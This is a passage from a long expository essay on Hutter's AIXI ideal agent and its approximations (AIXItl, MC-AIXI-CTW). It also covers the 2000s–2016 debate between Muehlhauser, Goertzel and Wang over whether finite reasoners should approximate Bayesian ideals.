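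Looking ahead raises the score further. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide on which resting at the bottom in cycle k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4), climbing gives none and sliding down gives 2^(−k). Climbing and then sliding yields over five times as much reward as resting for two cycles, but an agent that considers only the next reward never climbs on purpose. Legg and Hutter leave open how people would score, but suggest that they may not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

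A simple informal argument shows that AIXI gets the highest score over a fixed number of steps. If an environment μ is drawn at random with probability proportional to 2^(−K(μ)), then Υ is the agent's expected reward, up to a constant factor. An agent is a choice of action for every possible history, and its choice after one history doesn't restrict its choices after any other. So one can find the best agent by working backwards. For each history with one action left, the best agent takes the action with the highest expected remaining reward, counting only the environments that fit the history. The same rule then gives its choices with two actions left, and so on. AIXI's alternating sums and maxima carry out this calculation. Replacing another agent's choices with AIXI's in this order never lowers its score.

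The claim that AIXI gets the highest possible score is therefore a theorem, but a modest one. Legg and Hutter derived the score from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations, so the agent and the measure match by design. The proof does not use the fact that the weights favour short programs, so it would work with any other weights, though a different agent would then score highest.

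### Best on average, not everywhere

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives an example in which an agent with the best average reward can still receive none in the actual environment. The agent's first action is 0 or 1. In one environment, 0 leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 at every later step, and 1 leads to "hell", with no further reward. In a second environment, the outcomes are reversed. If the first environment has twice the weight of the second, AIXI chooses 0 and expects two thirds of the possible reward, which is the best average available. If the second environment is the real one, AIXI receives no reward, while an agent that chose 1 receives the maximum.

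Solomonoff's theorem does not help here, because AIXI's predictions converge to the truth only for the consequences of what it actually does. In hell, it quickly learns to predict that there will be no reward. Hutter concludes that no useful bound on an agent's shortfall can depend on the complexity of the environment alone.

Hutter proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. The agent that always chooses 1 also has this property in the heaven-and-hell example, so the property doesn't single out AIXI. In the same work, Hutter claims that AIXI is "universally optimal", which he expects to be true but doesn't prove.

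A stronger result holds for restricted classes of environment. If a single agent can eventually reach the best possible average reward in every environment of a class, then so can an agent that plans as AIXI does but with a mixture over only that class. Such classes include repeated games and many environments in which every mistake is reversible. The agent converges on the best average reward as it gains experience, not as it gains computing time, because it already has unlimited time to think between actions.

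### Running every program at once

In 1973, the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a universal method, now known as Levin search, for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring a large number. It runs all programs side by side, gives each program of ℓ bits a share 2^(−ℓ) of the processor's time, and stops when one prints an answer that passes the check. If some program of ℓ bits would find the answer in time t by itself, Levin search takes at most about 2^ℓ × t.

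The factor 2^ℓ stays the same regardless of problem size, so Levin search is as fast as the fastest program for the job, ignoring constant factors. But the constants are enormous. If a 20-bit program needs one second, Levin search may take 12 days, and with a 40-bit program it may take 35,000 years. Trevisan (2010) studies whether this exponential dependence on program length could become polynomial in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*. The method is usable for very short programs, and *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) describes a version of it as a way to approximate Solomonoff induction.

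Levin search treats one extra bit of program length as equivalent to a doubling of running time. In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built a similar tradeoff into the prior itself. Solomonoff's prior gives a short program its full weight however long it takes to print the data, whereas Schmidhuber's speed prior roughly halves a program's weight each time its running time doubles. This makes the prior computable, because very slow programs together carry so little weight that one can leave them out and know the size of the error. An agent that uses the speed prior assumes that its environment can be computed quickly, and the ideal agent under that assumption is not AIXI.

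### AIXItl

Hutter wanted a computable agent that kept AIXI's measure. The obvious approach is to limit the mixture to environments that programs of at most l bits can simulate in time t, then plan exhaustively. Hutter shows that this takes about 2^l times as much computation as exhaustive planning in a known environment, and adds that the agent would be useless even without that factor. In chess, for example, it would be guaranteed only to match an exhaustive player with a reasonable time limit, and such a player is very poor, as Shannon had predicted.

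AIXItl searches through agents instead of environments. At every step, each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the total reward it will earn from then on, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. A worthless program could always be selected by outputting huge estimates, so Hutter admits only programs with a proof that their estimates never exceed their expected reward under AIXI's mixture.

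Before its first action, AIXItl writes out every bit string of a fixed length l_P and checks whether it is a valid proof, in some system of formal logic, that a particular program never overestimates. It keeps only the programs that have such a proof and are at most l bits long. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs on the actual history, stops any that take longer than t, and sets their estimates to zero. It then carries out the action with the highest estimate and receives an observation and reward. It keeps all the remaining programs from cycle to cycle, so one that ranked low early on can rank highest later.

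Hutter proved that AIXItl's estimate of its reward is always at least as high as that of any program that has at most l bits, runs for at most time t per cycle and has a proof of at most l_P bits. This doesn't guarantee the highest reward, because AIXItl chooses programs by their provable estimates. If program A would earn 90 but has a provable estimate of only 20, and program B would earn 50 and has a provable estimate of 40, AIXItl follows B. Hutter doubts that sophisticated programs ever make good decisions without any justification for them, but concedes that the justification may not translate into a provable estimate in reasonable time. Another difficulty is that a program may have to continue a plan that a different program began, like a chess player who takes over someone else's game.

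Each cycle takes time on the order of t × 2^l. For programs of only 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, 2^l is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If each program ran for one microsecond, a single action would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years. Preparation takes even longer, in proportion to l_P² × 2^(l_P), because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program.

AIXItl takes about 2^l times as long as the programs it compares, so it isn't one of them. A machine fast enough to run AIXItl could also run other programs that use all of that time, and the theorem doesn't cover those. AIXItl is therefore not bounded-optimal in Russell and Subramanian's strict sense. Their looser standard ignores constant factors, and 2^l is constant for a fixed l, but their own universal program needed a machine only four times faster, not 2^l times.

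The convergence claim has some support here. A program can approximate AIXI's expected reward from below, so there are programs whose provable estimates come as close to it as one likes, given enough time. As the limits l, t and l_P grow, AIXItl's estimates approach AIXI's. Hutter expects AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's too, "in some sense", but doesn't prove it.

AIXItl's candidates include every short program that meets the conditions, whatever its method, so a rule of thumb with a good provable estimate can be chosen. AIXItl is therefore also not a shortened AIXI. If it ever did well within realistic limits, its success might come from programs that resemble AIXI very little.

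### An agent that ran on a workstation

In a 2011 journal article, Veness, Ng, Hutter and their colleagues described an agent they had built, usually known as MC-AIXI-CTW. It keeps the outline of AIXI's equation but replaces both of its impossible parts with fast algorithms. Monte Carlo tree search (MC) replaces exhaustive planning, and context-tree weighting (CTW) replaces the mixture over all programs.

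Context-tree weighting predicts a history one bit at a time. Each hypothesis is a tree that determines how many of the latest bits matter. One tree might use only the last bit if it was a 1, but also the bit before it if the last bit was a 0. For each of these contexts, the algorithm counts how often a 0 and a 1 have followed. If a context has been followed by *a* zeros and *b* ones, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1), so three ones and no zeros give 87.5%.

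There are 458,330 trees that look back at most five bits. For 96 bits, the depth used in most of the tests, the number of trees has more than 10²⁸ digits. Context-tree weighting nevertheless averages over all of them exactly, with more weight on smaller trees. At each point n in the largest tree it calculates

$$P_w^n = \tfrac{1}{2} P_{\mathrm{kt}}^n + \tfrac{1}{2} P_w^{n0} P_w^{n1}$$

P_kt is the probability of the data if one looks no further back than this context, and the other term covers every way of looking further back. Each new bit affects only the contexts that match the latest history, one for each depth, so the algorithm updates about a hundred numbers. It saves effort through algebra and never uses a list of hypotheses, complete or cut short.

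The agent plans by using its predictions to simulate possible futures. At each simulated decision, it favours actions with a high average reward in earlier simulations, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. Once a simulation goes beyond the futures already explored, the agent acts at random until it reaches its planning horizon, then uses the total reward to update its averages. When time runs out, it takes the action with the best average. With unlimited simulations, this method gives the same answer as exhaustive planning.

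Veness and colleagues tested MC-AIXI-CTW on eight small problems and a version of Pac-Man. In Tiger, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and gold behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for opening the door with the gold, loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger, and loses 1 each time it listens. Listening gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. After one report, opening the door where the tiger was not reported loses 6.5 points on average. After two reports that agree, opening that door gains about 6.7. An agent that listens until one door has two more reports than the other averages about 1.08 points per move. MC-AIXI-CTW, which had to learn all of this from experience, averaged 1.12 over 5,000 moves.

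The table shows the resources the agent needed to play almost as well as possible on each small problem. The last column is for a version whose simpler planner tries each immediate action followed by random ones and builds no tree.

| Problem | Moves of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Average reward, tree search | Average reward, simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
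| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased player | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker (a three-card game) | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

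Some of these scores are easy to check. A win at tic-tac-toe is worth 2 and takes at least three moves, so nobody can average more than 0.67 per move. In Kuhn poker, the second player can average at most 1/18, or 0.056, a round against a perfect opponent.

MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two rival learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on all eight problems. U-Tree did well on most of them but became too slow for long runs. Active-LZ learned much more slowly and couldn't attempt tic-tac-toe, because it would have had to go through all 19,683 possible observations at every step. Better prediction seems to explain more of the success than deeper planning. Tree search made a large difference only in Extended Tiger, where the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and can open a door only after standing up. On six of the other seven problems, the simpler planner came within 0.03 of tree search.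 Veness and colleagues attribute the small difference to their modest choice of problems.

More simulations helped most in the two Tiger problems, and about 1,000 per move were enough for good play on most of the others. Pac-Man was much harder, with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, a 17 × 17 maze the agent could not see as a whole, and four ghosts it could see only in a direct line. Scores in Pac-Man rose with both experience and search. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are harmless, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

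The agent differs from AIXI in two important ways. First, it lacks the computing power to plan far enough ahead to see the value of exploring, which AIXI could see with the two buttons. Veness and colleagues therefore made it act at random some of the time while it was learning. They also set the depth of the trees and the planning horizon separately for each problem. Second, the agent uses a different set of hypotheses. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter paper on the project, states that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved". But if the rewards followed the binary digits of π, AIXI would soon predict them, because a short program prints those digits, while they would appear random to an agent that looks back 96 bits, however fast its computer. Veness and colleagues themselves thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

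Their convergence results therefore concern a more limited ideal than AIXI. If the next observation depends only on a fixed number of recent steps, the rules never change, and no mistake is permanent, the agent's average reward should approach the best possible, though they admit that the argument is not completely rigorous. More experience and more search bring the agent closer to optimal play in such games, but not closer to AIXI.

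### From exhaustive search to efficient programs

*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) suggests viewing a practical general AI as something similar to AIXItl, with a heuristic search in place of the exhaustive one. The heuristics would suit the goals and environments the agent cares about. This description excludes very little, since one could call even the rule of driving to the nearest unvisited place a search through routes in which the heuristic has removed all but one. A stronger claim would be that gradual improvements can turn AIXItl into an efficient program while keeping its guarantee. Nobody has proved this, and Hutter thought that removing the factor 2^l without losing universality would almost certainly be very difficult.

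Part of the difficulty is that AIXI's theory measures how much an agent has to learn but not how much it has to calculate. Hutter's example is a coded message whose key is the product of two large primes. AIXI needs very little data to learn to read such messages, because a few lines describe the method (find the two primes, then decode). A real machine can know the same method and still fail because finding the primes takes too long. A prior that favours short programs does not account for this computing time, although the speed prior would to some extent.

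MC-AIXI-CTW is better evidence for the more careful guidance claim. Its builders learned from AIXI's equation which two parts they needed and how to connect them, and the resulting agent gives more weight to simple hypotheses, updates by Bayes's formula and looks ahead. But both parts came from other work. Context-tree weighting is a 1995 method for compressing data, and the tree search generalises a 2006 algorithm that did well in Go programs. Comparisons with two rivals on eight small problems can't show that other principles would do worse.

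Hutter raised a deeper doubt about whether efficient minds can be derived from the ideal. Evolution has performed an immense amount of computation and may have stored some of the results in human genes, where they would guide human reasoning. If intelligence depends on such results, an efficient program would have to contain them, and Hutter accepts that no one could then derive it from a simple formal definition of intelligence.

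## The dispute over whether finite minds approximate the ideal, 2000s to 2016

AIXI's defenders and critics mostly agreed that no machine would ever run it exactly, but they disagreed about whether it had any implications for machines that people might build. Many of the defenders were at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of future AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Two of the main critics, Ben Goertzel and Pei Wang, were building AI systems of their own.

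### Solving the problem with infinite computing power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, defended the study of ideal agents under the name "unbounded analysis". It means working out which program would solve a problem on an impossibly large computer before looking for one that would run on a real computer. He argued that someone who can't do the first task is confused about the problem, and that a faster computer wouldn't fix this.

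The history of chess is the standard example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He correctly argued that a man was hidden inside, but also that no machine could ever play chess, because each step of a calculation follows from the one before, whereas a chess position doesn't determine the next move. Poe had found the real difficulty, which is that the possibilities branch, but a mechanical procedure can deal with branching. Shannon's exhaustive search shows how, even though no machine can finish it. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion 47 years later, which required new ideas, such as a way to skip lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move.

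Unbounded analysis can also expose empty formalism. A theorist might define the best chess move as the one with the most "goodness", represent goodness with a Greek letter and prove things about it. But the theorist couldn't write the part of a program that calculates goodness, even for an infinitely fast computer. Shannon's labels of win, draw and loss pass this test. AIXI passes a looser version, which allows an imaginary computer that can also do things no ordinary computer of any size could do.

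Yudkowsky's principle is interesting as a claim that people understand problems sooner if they look for the unbounded solution first, and chess is one case in its favour. As a claim about programs, the principle is trivially true, because a program that solves a problem on a small computer also solves it on a large one. Read this way, it gives no reason to look for the unbounded solution first, since anyone with a working practical program already has one.

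Russell and Subramanian's letter sorter is a case against the view that finite minds approximate the ideal. With unlimited computing power, the machine would run its most accurate neural network instantly and wouldn't need a sequence of networks. That solution is correct, but it doesn't help the designer choose a sequence for a machine with limited computing power.

Advocates of unbounded analysis know about this danger. One of their examples is an agent that must decide whether to build a successor with the same goals. The agent could simulate the successor exactly, but then it has to be larger than the successor, and the interesting case is a successor that is more capable. They therefore add the missing difficulty as a new requirement, that the agent must approve the successor without predicting its every action, and look for an unbounded solution again. This seems sensible, though it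 reintroduces the limits one at a time. It is also only advice to theorists, and it doesn't require a real mind to resemble the ideal agent or to improve by trying to resemble it.

### Science as an approximation to Bayes

Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, did make those further claims in the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, a written exchange from early 2012. Muehlhauser favoured what he called Technical Rationality, which combines the laws of logic, probability and decision theory with psychologists' findings about how people break them. Goertzel favoured reason and science in general but thought this formal version had no record of success. Muehlhauser replied that science was that record. He argued that it had worked better than faith and tradition because it came closer to perfect Bayesian reasoning, and that it could work better still if scientists tried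 harder to approximate that ideal. He would give an AI the most accurate possible model of reality by using computable approximations of Solomonoff induction and Bayesian decision theory.

Bayes's formula does explain one advantage of science, which is that it runs tests whose results depend on whether a hypothesis is true. Suppose a doctor is 50% sure that a treatment works, and runs a trial that succeeds 80% of the time if the treatment works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. One success raises the probability that the treatment works to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. Now suppose a healer credits every recovery to the same treatment and blames every failure on the patient's lack of faith. For the healer, each result is equally probable whether or not the treatment works, so P(e|h) equals P(e) and no result changes the probability.

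It is much harder to show that science as a whole succeeds because it resembles Bayesian reasoning. Goertzel called this account naive, and pointed out that a result counts as evidence in science only when most of the community accepts it as a real observation. Using the formula depends on that process having already happened. Good instruments, published methods and rivals eager to find mistakes might explain just as much of science's success. Muehlhauser didn't suggest a way to test his explanation, which would require measuring how closely various methods resemble Bayesian reasoning, without considering how well they work, and then checking whether the closer ones work better.

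The two also disagreed about how useful the formal tools are to people. Goertzel had advised a project on the cognitive biases of professional data analysts. He thought reducing these biases would help the analysts, but was unsure how much compared with, say, a better workplace culture. Muehlhauser called this a straw man. He wrote that, under Technical Rationality, people should not be taught about biases if teaching them lowered a project's expected value.

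That reply protects the guidance claim but makes the guidance much less useful. If the ideal includes whatever works best, advice to follow it can never be wrong, yet nobody can follow it without first finding out what works best. Good's type II rationality has the same difficulty. Goertzel responded by separating the belief that formal rationality is the right way to solve problems in principle from the belief that using its tools explicitly is a good tactic. A person can hold either belief without the other, and Muehlhauser's reply defends only the first.

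### What Cox's theorem assumes

Goertzel's main argument was about the mathematical case for probability, which rests partly on a theorem that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946. According to Van Horn's summary in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference* (2003), any system of plausible reasoning that meets certain requirements of consistency and common sense has the same structure as probability theory.

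One requirement is that different routes to a conclusion give the same answer. Suppose that it may rain, the bus may be late, and Ann may miss her train. Let x be the plausibility of rain, y that of a late bus if it rains, and z that of a missed train if both happen. Cox assumed that some function F combines two such numbers into the plausibility of both things happening. To find the plausibility of all three, one can combine the first two numbers and then bring in the third, or combine the last two and then bring in the first. The answers must agree:

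$$F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))$$

Averaging fails this test. If x, y and z are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, averaging gives 0.55 by the first route and 0.65 by the second. Multiplying gives 0.192 by both. Under some further conditions, every function that passes is multiplication on a suitable scale, which is the product rule of probability.

Goertzel argued that the theorem covers only reasoners who reach the same conclusion whichever way they work it out. Ensuring this would take arbitrarily large amounts of computing power, which no real reasoner has. He concluded that the theorem doesn't apply to real reasoners and so gives them no reason to use probability theory. He thought the same of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's argument that inconsistent betting odds expose a person to a guaranteed loss.

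Cases where the routes disagree are easy to find. Someone who has a few seconds to judge whether 8,051 is prime might recall that about one number in nine of that size is prime, notice that this one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and arrive at about 42%. With a few more minutes, the same person would find that it is 83 × 97, and the probability would be zero. Both answers come from arithmetic alone. Checking whether a large set of beliefs is consistent can take far longer. If the set concerns 100 yes-or-no facts, a machine that tests a trillion combinations of answers per second needs about 40 billion years to test them all. Far better methods exist, but nobody knows one that is quick for every set. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, some epistemologists think complete consistency is the wrong standard for human beliefs because a complete check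 is impossible.

One step in Goertzel's argument is too hasty. The product rule depends on recognising that the two ways of grouping rain, bus and train describe the same event, which any reasoner can do. A finite reasoner cannot recognise *every* pair of equivalent statements, but a defender of Cox could ask for agreement only where the reasoner knows that two statements are equivalent, and it isn't clear that the derivation needs more. Finite reasoners would then have a reason to follow the product rule, but their probabilities could still be inconsistent wherever they had missed an equivalence, as with 8,051.

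Other critics had doubts that don't depend on computing power. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern (1999) gave several sets of assumptions sufficient to prove a theorem like Cox's, but judged all of them rather strong and arguably unnatural. Davis (2013) argued that such theorems show only that some probabilistic model exists, not that anyone could use it. A model of 30 yes-or-no facts needs more than a billion numbers in general, but only 30 if the facts are independent. Practical models depend on independence assumptions, which Cox's theorem doesn't supply.

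### Whether closer to consistent is better

Muehlhauser accepted that nobody has infinite computing power, but argued that Bayesian probability theory is an ideal that finite beings can approximate. Goertzel answered that no theorem establishes the best way to reason when resources are very limited. Without such a theorem, he wrote, the belief that it is best to use the rules of probability explicitly is an act of faith.

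The missing theorem might be that, among all systems with the same resources, the most intelligent is the one whose reasoning comes closest to probability theory. Goertzel himself raised this as an open question. If "closest" means most nearly consistent, a small example shows that the claim is false.

Two forecasters have one minute each. The first spends it checking that the probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 100%, and announces 50% for each. The second sees dark clouds out of the window and announces a 90% chance of rain and a 15% chance of no rain, which is inconsistent because the two add up to 105%. Each forecaster's score is the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the truth (1 for what happens, 0 for what doesn't), so lower is better. The first forecaster always scores 0.5. The second scores 0.0325 if it rains and 1.5325 if it doesn't. If clouds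 like these bring rain nine times in ten, the second forecaster averages 0.1825, which is far better than the first despite the inconsistency.

The example also partly supports Muehlhauser. Suppose the second forecaster takes 2.5 points off each number, which gives a consistent 87.5% and 12.5%. The score then improves, falling by 0.00125 whether or not it rains, so consistency is worth having if it takes no extra effort. But looking out of the window gained about 250 times as much, and a forecaster with only a minute should do that first. Goertzel's remark about analysts and workplace culture made a similar point.

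In 2016 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proved some theorems about reasoners that can't check everything. They described a computable procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it finds proofs. Its defining property is that if the probabilities are treated as market prices, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. It follows that each probability converges, that the probabilities become consistent in the limit, and that the procedure learns to assign high probabilities to provable statements in a series well before it could prove them one by one. So even a reasoner that is never fully consistent at any particular time can have a mathematical reason to use probabilities. These results support a version of the convergence claim, but they concern the long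 run and don't help a reasoner with little time, and the procedure is far too slow to use.

### How the exchange ended

A week after proposing to build AI from approximations of Solomonoff induction, Muehlhauser wrote that he wasn't sure how much he and Goertzel disagreed about it. He had already agreed that no machine would use the method itself, because it isn't computable. He explained that he had meant that the method is provably optimal given infinite computation, subject to some qualifications.

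That is the ceiling claim, which is supported by proofs and which Goertzel had not disputed. Muehlhauser had argued for much more. The optimality of Solomonoff induction with infinite computing power doesn't explain why science beats faith, or show that a finite machine should approximate Solomonoff induction. Muehlhauser didn't withdraw those guidance and description claims, but he stopped defending them in the exchange. He noted that he and Goertzel seemed to disagree about the applications of probability theory, and referred readers to an essay.

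Goertzel's position was milder than his talk of faith suggests. One component of OpenCog, the AI system he was developing, learned small programs and favored short ones, an idea he took from Solomonoff's theory. Another reasoned with probabilities, using Bayes's formula among other rules. He regarded both as useful tools alongside other methods. So he accepted the careful guidance claim for parts of a system but rejected it as a general principle. He also admired the attempts to build practical systems on Hutter's theory, but wasn't very optimistic that they would lead to a powerful system.

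### Dividing by the cost of computation

If no theorem identifies the best way to reason with limited resources, one option is to define intelligence in a way that takes those limits into account. One contributor to *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a selection of mailing-list messages, argues that any finite system will achieve some complex goals better than others. If so, a score for finite agents has to specify which goals and environments matter.

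Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposed two measures along these lines, both inspired by the Legg-Hutter score. Pragmatic general intelligence is an agent's expected success at achieving goals, averaged over some chosen distribution of goals and environments. Efficient pragmatic general intelligence is the same thing divided by the computation that the agent uses. One can write it as

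$$\Pi_{\mathrm{eff}}(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T,\,Q} \frac{\nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\eta_{\pi,\mu,g,T}(Q)}{Q}\; V_{\mu,g,T}^{\pi}$$

where ν is the weight of an environment μ, γ is the weight of a goal g in that environment, V is the agent's expected success at the goal over a period T, and η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses Q units of computation in the process.

AIXI gets the lowest score on Goertzel's measure, zero, because it uses an infinite amount of computation. The best agent by this measure must therefore be finite. The proof that AIXI has the highest Legg-Hutter score still holds, but the Legg-Hutter measure does not account for how much computation an agent uses.

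Dividing by computation can rank programs oddly, though. In the earlier example, the full planner earned 100 for 10 seconds of computing on the slow machine, and the rule of thumb earned 80 for one second. Their efficiency scores are 10 and 80, which seems reasonable for a slow machine, but a blind guess that earns 5 in a hundredth of a second scores 500. A faster machine doesn't change the order, because each program still performs the same number of operations. The planner therefore loses even when computing is so fast that everyone would prefer the better plan. Russell and Subramanian's rule avoids both problems by subtracting a penalty for delay from the value of the answer, but someone has to decide how large the penalty for each second should be.

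### Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

In *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality* (2011), Wang argues that traditional models of rationality assume that knowledge or resources are sufficient in some way, and that minor revisions or extensions cannot repair them. In his view, a model for insufficient knowledge and resources has to assume that insufficiency from the start.

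For Wang, "insufficient" is a stronger condition than "limited". A pocket calculator has limited resources, but they are sufficient for every sum it accepts. An intelligent system must meet three conditions that a calculator can avoid. It is finite, so it has to manage its own time and memory. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment, and each has a deadline or loses value with delay. It is also open, so people can tell it anything or ask anything of it, even if this conflicts with what it believes or exceeds what it can do.

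Under these conditions no solution is guaranteed to be correct or optimal, but some are better justified than others. By adaptation, Wang means that the system uses past experience to predict the future and to divide up its resources. This is an attempt, and it can fail. In Legg and Hutter's story of the twenty ten-dollar notes, the player who says "yes" to the thirteenth and is shot has still adapted in Wang's sense, because the player used past experience to predict what would happen.

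The argument that removing the insufficiency of knowledge and resources changes the problem being studied depends on a contrast with ordinary computing. In *Computation and Intelligence in Problem Solving*, Wang argues that the concept of computation assumes sufficient knowledge and resources: a well-defined problem, a known algorithm for it, and enough time and memory to run the algorithm. On his account, people need intelligence when at least one of these is missing, and a system that has them all is only executing a procedure. Wang adds that people don't usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by checking every possibility and picking the best, which is basically what AIXI does. He also observes that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit. He concludes that Legg and Hutter's definition describes a different problem from his, not that it is wrong.

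AIXI is a less clear case than this suggests. It starts without sufficient knowledge of its environment and learns from experience, so it meets part of Wang's definition. It fails the requirement to be finite, because its resources are unlimited, and arguably the requirement to be open, because it assumes that a computer could simulate its environment.

Wang's view also allows a reply to Legg and Hutter's objection that it would be odd to deny intelligence to machines that had escaped the usual limits. He defines intelligence as a capacity, and a machine that can cope well with too little time keeps that capacity when it has more. AIXI lacks it because, by definition, AIXI can't choose an action until it has finished an infinite calculation.

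Wang's own system, NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), is meant to show that one can build on the new assumption. One difference from probability theory, Wang writes in *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, is that NARS uses two numbers to measure the evidence for a belief. The first is the share of the evidence that is positive, and the second rises with the total amount of evidence. For the belief that swans are white, observing three white swans out of four gives 0.75 and 0.8, while observing 300 out of 400 gives 0.75 and about 0.998.

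This difference seems smaller than Wang claims, because a Bayesian program can also keep track of the amount of evidence, as the context-tree method in Veness and colleagues' agent does by storing separate counts of zeros and ones. A more important difference is how NARS uses its time. It works on many tasks in parallel, gives more time to those with higher priority, and rarely pursues a task to its logical end. What it considers depends on which beliefs its recent experience has made prominent, so it may answer the same question differently at different times. For that reason, Wang says, NARS has no fixed algorithm for any type of problem, although each small step follows one.

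Wang considers bounded optimality closer to what AI needs than the older ideals, but still not right. He argues that NARS can't choose one program from a given set because it has to put together a new process for each task under unpredictable time pressure. But Russell and Subramanian compare programs from the outside, and NARS is itself a program on a machine, so a judge could ask whether any other program would do better on the same machine in the same environments. Wang could reply that nobody can list the environments of an open system beforehand. That is a fair point about measurement, but it doesn't show that bounded optimality is the wrong goal.

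Wang's view conflicts most directly with the guidance and description claims. If the right principles differ for finite systems, moving closer to AIXI is not generally an improvement, and human reasoning is not a poor copy of it. His view leaves the ceiling claim untouched, though he would say that claim isn't about intelligence. He also accepts that in a stable environment a fixed program is usually simpler and more efficient than an adaptive system like his, and that neither works in a completely unpredictable environment.

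Wang's definition was the most agreed-upon in a survey with 567 participants, although some of them objected to its constraint on resources, according to OpenNARS's *State of AI at the dawn of 2021*. OpenNARS develops Wang's system, so it isn't a neutral source. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, suggests that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role, as it does when people call an animal or a human expert intelligent. The shot player example shows why this matters, because if only the attempt counts, a system could adapt correctly all its life and never succeed at anything.

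### Abstraction with and without limits

Another objection to the ideal concerns abstraction and doesn't depend on how anyone defines intelligence. Much of thinking consists of abstraction, which means treating different situations as the same for some purpose. An engineer describes the gas in a cylinder by its temperature and pressure and ignores the molecules. Shannon's practical chess program counts weak pawns. A mind with unlimited resources could follow every molecule and every line of play, so it would need neither shortcut. If abstraction exists only because resources are scarce, then the ideal agent lacks something central to intelligence, and so would a shortened version of that agent.

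The premise is true of chess. The rules are completely known, so concepts such as the weak pawn only save calculation. But a shortage of data also leads to abstraction, and unlimited computing power doesn't remove that shortage. Solomonoff induction still has to predict unseen bits, which it does by giving more weight to short programs, and a short program can fit a long history only by treating many moments alike. For example, a program that alternates 0 and 1 fits a million alternating bits with one rule. So the ideal agent has something like the abstractions that help with learning but lacks the ones that help with calculating, which may well be the majority in a mind that has to act within seconds.

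Defenders of the ideal can reply that it may explain why a mind succeeds without describing how the mind works. Suppose, in chess again, that White has a single pawn heading for the far end of the board, where it will become a queen, and Black's king is trying to catch it. Players imagine a square with the pawn's remaining path as one side. If the king can step into this square on its move, it will catch the pawn. An experienced player can see at a glance whether it will, without working through the moves.

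Exhaustive search shows why the rule is good, because the rule gives the same result as the search in nearly every such race. The search also finds the exceptions, such as positions in which another piece stands in the king's way. To that extent the reply is correct, and it saves the part of the description claim about closeness in score. But players have a rule at all because their time is limited, and the search doesn't explain why they think of a square, how quickly they see it, or which positions they get wrong.

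The reply also works only where people do well. When a player misjudges the race, comparison with perfect play identifies the mistake but not its cause. Perfect play also gives limited guidance. A teacher who knew the correct result of every position could check any rule a pupil proposed, but someone would still have to come up with the rule of the square.

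## Faults found in the ideal itself, 2011 to 2026

Wang and Goertzel objected to AIXI mainly because it requires resources that no real machine has. Other objections would apply even to a machine that could run AIXI exactly. Many of these came from people who work on AIXI's theory, including Hutter, and several are theorems.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

Suppose a left button always pays 50 cents, while a right button has paid nothing so far but might start paying a dollar at any time. For an agent that looks 100 presses ahead, trying the right button loses 50 cents if it still pays nothing and gains $50 if it has started paying. Trying it is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that it has started paying is above about 1%. A Bayesian agent has to divide its probability among infinitely many possible starting times and the possibility that the button never pays. The later its last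 failed trial, the less probability remains for the starting times after that trial. Eventually their total probability falls below 1%, and the agent never tries the right button again, so it won't find out if the button later starts paying.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked whether any agent can avoid this. They defined two standards. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent plays optimally in the limit, in every environment of some class. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent has to do so only on average:

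$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \left[ V_\mu^*(h_t) - V_\mu^\pi(h_t) \right] = 0$$

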